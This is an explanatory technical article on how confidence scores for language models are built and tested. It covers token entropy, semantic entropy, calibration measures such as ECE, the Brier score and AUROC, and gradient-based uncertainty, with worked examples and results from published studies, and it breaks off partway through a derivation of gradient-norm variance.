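# Confidence Scores for Language Models from Token Entropy and Gradient Saliency

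## What is a confidence score, and how is one tested?

A confidence score is a number attached to a language model's output that indicates how far a user should rely on it. The output might be an answer to a trivia question, a piece of code or a forecast of a physical quantity. Some scores use only the model's text. For example, a user can ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question twenty times and count how often the answers agree. Other scores use signals from inside the model's computation. One is the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible next tokens. Another is the gradient, which measures how strongly an output depends on each token or parameter. A 2024 score for forecasts of fusion experiments combines entropy and the gradient.

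In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish confidence, the belief that a particular prediction is correct, from uncertainty, the dispersion of a model's predictive state. Confidence can be tested against whether predictions are correct, but dispersion has no true value to check against. Neither entropy nor a gradient is inherently a confidence score. Using entropy as one assumes that low dispersion goes with correct answers, and that assumption needs testing.

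### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unbelievable" might break into "un", "believ" and "able"). Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if the vocabulary held only the tokens Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, and the model gave them logits of 3, 1 and 0 after the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the exponentials would be 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, and the probabilities would be 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The program running the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats, so a ten-token answer comes with ten probability distributions, one for each token.

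Token entropy summarizes a distribution as a single number, H = −Σ p ln p, measured in nats. For the Canberra distribution, the three terms are 0.143, 0.248 and 0.133, and the entropy is 0.52 nats. If the three logits were equal, each token would have a probability of one third and the entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three tokens. If one token had all the probability, the entropy would be zero. Entropy does not depend on which token has which probability, so if the logits of Canberra and Sydney were swapped, the model would favor a wrong answer and the entropy would still be 0.52 nats.

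To compute logits, the model first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates that vector using the tokens before it. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A final matrix turns the last layer's hidden state into logits. To predict a quantity instead of text, engineers can attach a prediction head, a small network that maps hidden states to a number.

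A gradient is a list of derivatives, each measuring how much an output changes per small change in one of the quantities it depends on. Suppose a prediction head computes y = 2a + 0.1b, where a and b stand in for the hidden states of two tokens. The derivatives with respect to a and b are 2 and 0.1, so raising a by 0.01 raises y by 0.02, while the same change in b raises it by 0.001. Derivatives used to measure each token's influence in this way are called gradient saliency. We can also differentiate y with respect to the head's weights, 2 and 0.1, in which case the derivatives are a and b. At a = 3 and b = 4, this gradient is (3, 4), and its length, called the parameter gradient norm, is 5. Some researchers use this norm as a sign of uncertainty.

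A flat distribution can come from the question or from the model. Many names suit a cat, and no amount of training data would make one of them the right answer; this is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data could supply. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model trained mostly on English and then used on a language with few written sources. The distinction between the two kinds depends on the setting, since two classes may overlap when a system measures one feature but separate cleanly once it measures a second. A formula can split total entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, but it needs a probability distribution over the model's parameters, which researchers can only roughly approximate when there are billions of them.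 Token entropy from a single run does not separate the two parts. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, find the two-way split too crude for language models and instead trace uncertainty to the input, the parameters, the token distribution and the procedure that picks tokens.

### What users want from a score

A confidence score can do one of three jobs well and fail at the others. A user with limited time may only want the score to rank right answers above wrong ones, so they can check the doubtful ones first. Researchers call this discrimination. A user who must weigh the consequences of errors needs the score to be a probability, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Researchers call this calibration. Someone who runs a model in a changing environment may want the score to flag out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the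 model's training data.

Published tests mostly measure ranking. Of 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 try to predict whether an answer is correct, and 81 of those report only ranking measures. Only three papers test whether a score detects a problem with the input itself, such as an unanswerable, ambiguous or unfamiliar question.

To test whether a score can flag unfamiliar inputs, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measure how well the score separates them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes this procedure, which does not measure whether the model's answers are right. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) collected an image classifier's gradients on pictures from its own dataset and from others, then trained a small detector to tell the two groups apart. In most comparisons, the detector beat methods that use the network's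 activations. However, it was trained on samples of the unfamiliar pictures, which a user worried about unexpected inputs would not have. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a blurred picture of a well-known object should produce high uncertainty and a classifier can assign an object it has never seen to a known class with little uncertainty.

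### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Testing a confidence score requires first deciding which answers are right, which is difficult with free text. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but an exact string comparison would mark one of them wrong. Many researchers now use a second language model to grade answers, which handles paraphrase better but, as Kang and colleagues note, has its own biases. Grading errors affect every figure below.

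The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number overall. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9 and 70 are right. The gap, and the ECE, is 0.2. Add 100 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right, and the ECE falls to 0.1, because half the answers now sit in a bin with no gap. A plot of accuracy against confidence, bin by bin, is a reliability diagram; perfect calibration lies on its diagonal and overconfidence below.

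The Brier score does not use bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 100 answers at confidence 0.9 score 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. At a confidence of 0.7, which matches the true frequency, they would have scored 0.21, and no other constant does better. The Brier score is therefore called a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probability gives the lowest expected score. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score also splits into parts. One part, often called reliability, penalizes miscalibration (0.04 here, the square of the gap). Another, resolution, rewards a confidence score for sorting answers into groups with different accuracy (zero here, since all the answers share one confidence). The remainder, 0.21, reflects how mixed the outcomes are and is the same for every confidence score on those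 answers. The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus this remainder.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect it.

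Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, show how far the measures can diverge. They imagine a model that is right half the time and attach different scores to its answers. An oracle gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. A "probabilistic oracle" gives 0.75 and 0.25. A base-rate score gives 0.5 to everything, and a noisy version of it draws a random number between 0.25 and 0.75. The definitions above fix the values:

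| Score | ECE (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probabilistic oracle | 0.25 | 0.063 | 1 |
| Base rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Noisy base rate | 0.125 | 0.271 | 0.5 |

ECE doesn't measure how informative a score is, and this limit matters more than any of the technical ones. The probabilistic oracle separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet its ECE is the worst in the table, worse even than that of random noise. The base-rate score has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answer to check. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence also produces a deceptively low ECE wherever accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.97 has an ECE of 0.02.

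*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several signals on the same 842 questions, of which the model answered 28% correctly. After calibration, the confidence that the model stated in words had the lowest ECE, 0.037 with 15 bins, because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten experimental conditions it never rose above 0.50. A measure of consensus in the model's behavior had about twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the less useful signal.

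Researchers disagree about whether to ignore calibration and report AUROC alone. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) does so because models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that a token-based score need not be a probability of correctness, although ECE treats it as one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counters, in effect, that a model which inflates all its confidences equally keeps its AUROC while its numbers lose their meaning, and that deployment needs meaningful numbers. The probabilistic oracle supports both sides. A user who accepts answers scored above 0.5 filters them perfectly, but a user who requires 0.9 because mistakes would be serious never accepts any.

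Discrimination is worth checking first, though, because calibration is easier to repair. Given a set of answers already marked right or wrong, a user can fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. For the probabilistic oracle, the curve would map 0.75 to 1 and 0.25 to 0, which recovers the true oracle. This repair depends on new questions resembling the marked ones, and it cannot supply an ordering of the answers that the score does not already contain.

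ECE can also miss errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose 50 answers at confidence 0.6 include 45 right ones, and 50 at confidence 0.9 include only 30. Every confidence is off by 0.3, but if one bin covers both groups, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, and the ECE is zero. The result also depends on the number of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and found that its ECE changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the reported confidences were numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary slightly reassigned many answers at once. In the comparison on 842 questions, the model's worded confidence beat a probe of its internal states on ECE by 0.013 with 15 bins but by only 0.001 with 10.

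Some researchers address the binning problem by putting equal numbers of answers in each bin. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Neither method eliminates the problem, because according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of a squared version of the error is reliable without assumptions about the data. Small differences in ECE between two scores therefore deserve little weight, especially when the papers reporting them used different bins.

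### When the output is a number

A forecast of a temperature or a current is almost never exactly right, so the test must use the size of the error. A rank correlation can replace the AUROC as the measure of discrimination. Spearman's version ranks the confidences and the absolute errors separately, then computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. A good score gives a strongly negative value, since high confidence should go with small error. For example, if four forecasts have errors of 1, 2, 5 and 9 and confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the middle two confidences are in the wrong order and the correlation is −0.8. Swapping them would make it −1. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that this measure is insensitive to outliers. Like the AUROC, the correlation does not test whether the confidence values can be taken literally.

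For numerical predictions, coverage plays the role of calibration. The forecaster gives a range with each prediction and a probability that the range contains the true value, and the tester measures coverage by counting how often it does. If only 78 of 100 nominal 90% intervals contain the true value, the intervals are too narrow. Coverage can be gamed, as ECE can, because an interval wide enough to include every possible value always contains the true one, so Liang and colleagues also list average width. Even when the average width is sensible, intervals that are all the same width can reach exactly 90% coverage without showing which forecasts to doubt, just as the base-rate score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

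### What a user needs access to

Confidence stated in words and agreement between repeated answers can be measured from the model's text alone, so they work with any commercial service. Token entropy requires the next-token probabilities, but it can be approximated when a service provides them for only the few most likely tokens. Methods that use hidden states or gradients require the model's weights on a machine the user controls, and gradients also require a backward pass through the network, which ordinary text generation skips. Kang and colleagues therefore report results for several methods based on internal states for the open model Llama 3 8B but leave the same rows blank for GPT-4o-mini.

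Papers do not classify methods consistently. Kang and colleagues treat P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct, as a text-only method, while Ou and colleagues treat it as one that needs access to the model's internals. The second label fits the definition better because token probabilities do not appear in the text. A user without access to them could only repeat the question and count the replies.

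Deeper access to a model helps predict whether its answers are correct, though less than one might expect. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered trivia questions correctly. With features from the meanings of sampled answers, the AUROC was 0.871. Token-probability features raised it to 0.884 and hidden states to 0.908. On multiple-choice questions, the total gain from sampled meanings to the deepest level of access was about 0.01. The classifiers learned from labeled answers, so their results indicate how much usable information each level of access offers. The team also tested ready-made formulas, including mean token entropy, and none did better than the classifier at the same level.

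## What does token entropy say about whether an answer is right?

Mean token entropy, one of the ready-made formulas that Liang and colleagues tested, is only one way to turn token probabilities into a confidence score. A five-token answer has five entropies, and the score's designer has to choose which ones to count. That choice can change the score a lot even when the model's uncertainty about the fact stays the same.

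### From many entropies to one score

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model replies "It is Canberra." The table gives invented probabilities for the five tokens of this answer. The third row is the Canberra distribution used earlier.

| Token | Candidates and their probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| It | It 0.5, The 0.3, Can 0.2 | 1.03 |
| is | is 0.99, 's 0.01 | 0.06 |
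| Can | Can 0.844, Sydney 0.114, Melbourne 0.042 | 0.52 |
| berra | berra 1 | 0 |
| . | full stop 0.9, comma 0.1 | 0.33 |

The mean of the five entropies is 0.39. The maximum is 1.03, at "It", where the alternatives are different ways to begin a sentence. The entropy at "Can", where the alternatives are different cities, is 0.52, and only this number concerns the fact the user asked about.

Low-entropy tokens can dilute the mean. Adding five zero-entropy tokens to the answer would lower the mean to 0.19, even though the model would be just as uncertain about the city. The maximum avoids this problem, but it can be high just because one word has many synonyms. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of computer-generated code, uses both an average and a worst-token version of the score. The worst-token version suits code because one uncertain choice may signal an unreliable output, and one wrong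 operator can break a program.

Some of the variation in token entropy depends on the form of the text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured the certainty of five open reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words. Later pieces of a word also had higher certainty than the first piece, as with "berra" after "Can". An answer full of formulas can therefore look more certain than one in prose, whether or not it is right. Leaving the later pieces of words out of the score did not consistently improve it. Other researchers weight each token by an estimate of its importance.

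A simpler option is to score only the first token of the answer itself, as Gabriel and Wang (2026) do in *The First Token Knows*. They argue that this token often commits the model to a particular name. Their program skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", which works when the model replies with just a name. In the example above, a program that skipped nothing else would stop at "It" and measure uncertainty about the wording rather than the name.

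When a service returns probabilities for only the K most likely tokens, the entropy depends on whether the user rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. With K = 2, the entropy at "Can" falls from 0.524 to 0.391 without rescaling and to 0.365 with it. Zhou and colleagues use the top 20 tokens without rescaling, while Gabriel and Wang use the top 100 and rescale. The difference is larger for flat distributions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.61 nats, against 3.00 for one that spreads it over 20. If the user keeps only the top 20 tokens and doesn't rescale, the flatter distribution has an entropy of 0.92 and appears more confident than the other. With rescaling, both have an entropy of 3.00.

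The last choice is how to scale the entropy. Dividing it by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of possible tokens, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Gabriel and Wang divide by ln K, while *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size so that models with different vocabularies can be compared. At "Can", the confidence is 0.52 when the divisor is ln 3, 0.89 when it is ln 100, and 0.95 when it is the logarithm of a 100,000-token vocabulary. None of these is the probability that Canberra is correct. For any one model, the choice of divisor doesn't change the AUROC but can greatly change the ECE.

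### Wording and meaning

In the example, the largest entropy came from a choice of wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to remove uncertainty about wording from the score. They imagine a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats. The first two mean the same thing, so the model has two distinct answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy over meanings is 0.33 nats. If the second string were "Rome", all three answers would differ in meaning and the entropy over meanings would stay at 0.94 nats. Entropy over strings is therefore the same whether the model is fairly sure of Paris or split mainly between Paris and Rome.

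The method has three steps. The program first samples several answers to the same question; Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 are often enough. A smaller language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, then compares the answers in the context of the question. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. When the researchers labeled 300 generated answers by hand, this model's judgments were accurate 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. Finally, the program adds up the probabilities in each group c and computes the entropy over groups:

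SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

A sample never covers every possible meaning, so Kuhn and colleagues estimate this sum by averaging −ln p(c) over the groups they find. If the average counts every group equally, regardless of how many answers it contains, the estimate for the Paris example is 1.20 nats instead of 0.33.

Answer length also affects these scores. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers have lower probabilities and contribute more entropy. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this effect, but it assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Mean token entropy relies on the same assumption. Kuhn and colleagues point out that it can be false on a dataset like TriviaQA, where the reference answers are short and a long reply may indicate uncertainty.

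Semantic entropy predicted correctness better than ordinary entropy in tests on OPT, a family of open models, and its advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had earlier found that on coding tasks, the entropy of sampled answers predicted correctness less well as models grew. A plausible reason is that more capable models can write the same correct program in more ways.

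Semantic entropy is a modest predictor of correctness on newer models. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.75 for answers from GPT-4.1, depending on the dataset, and between 0.54 and 0.75 for Llama 4 Maverick. This may be partly because grouping answers by meaning doesn't detect errors that a model makes every time. If all twenty samples name Sydney, they form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly objects that most current methods are a form of clustering that measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, even though consistent answers can be false.

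### Hard questions and wrong answers

A good AUROC can also be misleading, because a score can achieve it by separating easy questions from hard ones without separating right answers from wrong ones within a question. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten have a certainty of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten have a certainty of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across the twenty answers but 0.5 within either question, because all the answers to a question have the same certainty.

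Their reasoning models behaved somewhat like this. When the team averaged entropy over each full response, the AUROC among responses to the same question was 0.532, barely better than guessing. In 66.4% of question pairs, the question that the model answered correctly more often also had the lower average entropy. The AUROC within questions varied by model and was 0.50 for both Qwen models and 0.67 for the smaller Gemma model.

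The gap between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token was a better summary of these probabilities than entropy. It scored 0.615 within questions and 0.740 across them. Its AUROC was 0.799 over all responses pooled together, but only 0.583 for pairs of responses to the same question. The pooled figure is so high because about 99% of the pairs compare responses to different questions. Part of the advantage across questions came from questions that a model always or never solved. When the team left those out, the score across questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666.

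The ability to find hard questions matters when deciding which ones to send to an expert. Choosing among five candidate solutions to one problem requires finding the right one, and mean entropy is of little help with that.

The first 1,000 tokens of a response already contained most of the information about how hard the question was, but almost none about whether that response would be right. Information about correctness was concentrated near the end. Scoring only the final answer's tokens, again by the logit gap, gave an average AUROC of 0.633 within questions.

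### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Low entropy on a wrong answer could mean that the model has learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tried to rule out that explanation. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again in a different setting, such as a message from a child with a big school project. The model now got some of them wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

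*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more natural prompts. It took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, and asked each one six times, once with the model's most likely tokens and five times with random sampling. A question counted as known if all six answers matched the reference, which was the case for about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% of the Natural Questions ones. New prompts then produced errors on about 4% to 14% of the known questions. Even a prompt that asked for truthful and accurate responses could cause an error, as when Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

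The team measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. They did not test mean token entropy, though the first two measures are also calculated from token probabilities. They set each threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made it stricter than a threshold set on the natural mix, where errors are rare. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers still had certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

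Semantic entropy sometimes rated fewer errors as certain than first-token probability did. For the base version of Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, first-token probability rated 40% of errors as certain and semantic entropy rated 20%. For the version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 29% and 31%.

Any imperfect score leaves some errors above its threshold, so these percentages alone don't establish a special kind of error. Better evidence is that base Mistral repeated more of its high-certainty errors across two kinds of prompt than chance explains. The errors common to both made up about 41% of the combined set on average, compared with 14% for random selections of its errors.

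The errors are also a small part of the model's output. The rates for base Mistral, measured by first-token probability, imply confident errors on roughly 1% of the TriviaQA questions it knows and 4% of the Natural Questions it knows. A user who checks only the uncertain answers will miss these errors, so how much they matter depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Citations and refusals

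Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, describe a case where entropy points in the wrong direction. They gave four small instruction-tuned models 100 questions with known answers and 100 prompts with no known answer, such as questions about invented people, future events or nonexistent papers. Entropy separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.757, but this figure doesn't measure how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones.

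The pattern was reversed for citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones. An invented reference such as "Smith et al., 2024" can have low entropy because it follows a familiar format. A real reference requires particular names and titles, and the model spreads its probability over more tokens when it produces them. Checking the highest-entropy references first would therefore mean checking the real ones before the invented ones.

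The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Only 25 of the 200 prompts concern invented citations, and Mason and Anand report no separate AUROC for them. Their captions are also inconsistent about whether fabricated answers in general have higher or lower entropy than true ones. It is safer to conclude that a familiar format can lower entropy whether or not the content is real.

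Refusals have low entropy for a similar reason. "I don't know" is a stock phrase, and a model that has learned when to use it produces it with as much certainty as a well-known fact. Mason and Anand conclude that as models get better at declining unanswerable questions, entropy becomes worse at separating those questions from answerable ones. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the score. A refusal should score low if the score is meant to show whether the model knows the answer, but high if it is meant to show whether the reply is acceptable, because a refusal is the right reply to an unanswerable question.

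Setting refusals aside before scoring would help, but a program first has to recognize them. The first automatic grader in the study, which looked for expected answers and typical refusal phrases, was only 68.8% accurate. Among other mistakes, it missed refusals such as "not a real syndrome".

### Questions with several valid answers

When a question has exactly one right answer, entropy and error are mathematically linked. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the true distribution over answers, p\*, and the model's distribution, p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p\* ln(p\*/p). The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and with one right answer it reduces to −ln p(right answer).

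High entropy then guarantees some error. If there are two possible answers and the entropy is 0.50 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.80, so the divergence is at least −ln 0.80, or 0.22, whichever answer is right. Low entropy guarantees less, because the model may have put nearly all its probability on the wrong answer. This can't happen often if the model's average error is small, so confident errors like those above are compatible with the theory as long as they are rare.

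When a question has several valid answers, entropy no longer tracks error. One question in the study asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*. The researchers set the true distribution at 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna, based on how often each appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. A model with exactly these probabilities has an entropy of 0.63 nats and zero divergence from the true distribution. If a model gives the same two probabilities on a question where only the answer at 0.33 is right, the entropy is still 0.63, but the divergence is −ln 0.33, or 1.11. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's distribution over answers can distinguish such cases.

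The tests covered six models on TriviaQA and on two datasets of ambiguous questions, which have several answers. Each score was judged by the chance that it correctly orders two questions by the model's divergence, a measure that works like the AUROC. Semantic entropy got 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on one of the ambiguous datasets and 0.57 to 0.67 on the other. Probes of the models' hidden states and disagreement between different models also did much worse on the ambiguous questions.

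However, this study defines error strictly. Most users would be content with a model that always answers "Elsa", since it is never wrong, but its divergence is infinite because it gives "Anna" no probability.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores predict which answers are right. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer, and another accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). The third omits information needed to answer it, and the only reply that counts as correct is a request for clarification. They measured how much accuracy improves as a user discards the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over five models.

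| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

Both scores fall by about a quarter to a third but remain well above random. Semantic entropy has almost no advantage here, because valid answers such as two desert animals differ in meaning as well as wording.

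The losses have opposite causes. Entropy is too high on questions with several right answers and too low on unclear questions. If a question has four equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, the entropy over answers is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, even though every answer is right. On unclear questions, the models almost never responded with a clarifying question. They answered one interpretation, with lower uncertainty than on ordinary wrong answers. Moving the threshold can't fix both problems, because a more lenient threshold accepts more of the varied right answers but also more of the confident guesses.

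### The case for a cheap score

Despite these failures, entropy may still be useful for choosing which replies to check, because it adds little to the cost of running a model. In the study by Mason and Anand, exporting token entropies added about 2.4%. Without any checking, 75.8% of the replies were acceptable. Checking the 10% of replies ranked most doubtful by entropy raised this to 81.7%, while checking 10% chosen by length raised it to 79.2%. Checking 30% raised it to 90.2% with entropy and 87.6% with length. Half the prompts had no answer, so the gains might be smaller in ordinary use. On five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, entropy computed from only the top five tokens still separated answerable from unanswerable prompts, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.88.

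Measuring certainty can also reduce the computation a model needs. Zhou and colleagues used the logit gap early in each response to decide how many responses to generate for a question, and the gap near the end to weight each response's vote on the final answer. Their method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a simple majority vote over 256 responses, and generated less than a fifth as many tokens.

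The strongest result for entropy itself comes from short factual questions. Gabriel and Wang compared first-token confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers grouped by meaning. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement and 0.700 for the confidence the models stated in words. The advantage over agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang claim that the two methods match. First-token confidence requires one generated answer, while the agreement method requires eleven and a second model to group them.

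The two scores have an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. For this kind of question, the first token's distribution already contains most of the information that repeated sampling provides. Gabriel and Wang limit their claim to short answers from memory and don't expect the score to catch confident falsehoods. A long answer can contain many separate claims, and the entropy of its first token has little bearing on the later ones.

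## What do gradients say about a model's uncertainty?

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, but not how easily that spread would change. Two models might both give Canberra a probability of 0.844, but slightly rewording the question might lower it to 0.6 in one model and leave it unchanged in the other. Gradients measure this sensitivity, and researchers use them in two ways.

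A gradient with respect to the input or the hidden states measures how much the output would change if the text changed slightly, while a gradient with respect to the parameters measures how much it would change if training had produced slightly different weights. The two can rank features differently. In the earlier prediction head, y = 2a + 0.1b with a = 3 and b = 4, changing b slightly hardly affects y, but changing the weight on b by the same amount affects y more than changing a or the weight on a would.

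### Gradients and token probabilities

Most of these methods start from ln p(y), where y is the token that the model produced. By the softmax formula,

ln p(y) = z_y − ln Σ e^(z_j)

where z_j is the logit of token j. A small increase in z_y raises the first term by the same amount and the second by p(y) times that amount, so the derivative is 1 − p(y). A small increase in the logit of some other token i changes only the second term, and the derivative is −p_i. The whole gradient is therefore the one-hot vector of y (1 for y and 0 for every other token) minus the vector of probabilities.

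Suppose y is the first of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The gradient is (0.1, −0.05, −0.05), and its length is about 0.12. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the gradient is (0.5, −0.25, −0.25), and its length is about 0.61. The less certain prediction has the longer gradient, which is why researchers use the length as a sign of uncertainty. As p(y) approaches 1, every component approaches zero, whether or not y is correct.

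Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, worked out what this means for a user who doesn't know the right answer. They wanted to find the examples that would teach a classifier the most, which are the ones with a large gradient for the correct label. Without the label, they used the classifier's own top answer instead. The squared length of the logit gradient for any answer y is

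Σ p_i² + 1 − 2p(y)

which is smallest for the most probable answer. The gradient for the model's own top answer is therefore a lower bound on the gradient for the correct one, and the bound can be very loose. If the logits of Canberra and Sydney were swapped, so that the model preferred Sydney with a probability of 0.844, the length would be 0.20 for Sydney and 1.22 for Canberra. Training on the right answer would change this model a lot, but anyone able to compute the second number already knows the answer.

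The same limit applies deeper in the network. By the chain rule, the gradient of ln p(y) with respect to any weight or hidden state is a sum over the vocabulary of each token's component of the logit gradient times the derivative of that token's logit. If the logit gradient is close to zero, this sum is too, unless the logits are extremely sensitive to that weight or hidden state.

For the weights of the output layer, the gradient's norm is the norm of the logit gradient times the norm of the last hidden state. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) breaks gradient scores for image classifiers into the same two parts. The only information an output-layer gradient norm can add to the token probabilities is therefore the norm of the hidden state. The meaning of a large gradient norm also depends on the function being differentiated. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting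 Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) differentiates a function that compares an image classifier's prediction with a uniform distribution, and finds larger norms for familiar data.

### From plausible parameters to a gradient norm

A parameter gradient can still have a principled interpretation. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) derives one from the idea that the finished model is only one of many parameter settings that are plausible given the training data. If those settings give very different probabilities for the same answer, the model's epistemic uncertainty is high.

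Suppose two settings are equally plausible and give an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The variance of these probabilities, 0.04, is the epistemic part. Within each setting, whether the answer occurs is still random, with variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The average of these, 0.17, is the aleatoric part. The parts add up to 0.21, the variance of an event with the average probability of 0.7.

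Nobody can list the plausible settings of a large model, so Grünefeld and colleagues make two approximations. The first is a Taylor expansion, which treats p as a straight-line function of the parameters near their trained values. If g is the gradient of p and Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters (how much each one could vary, and which vary together), the epistemic variance is approximately

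gᵀ Σ g

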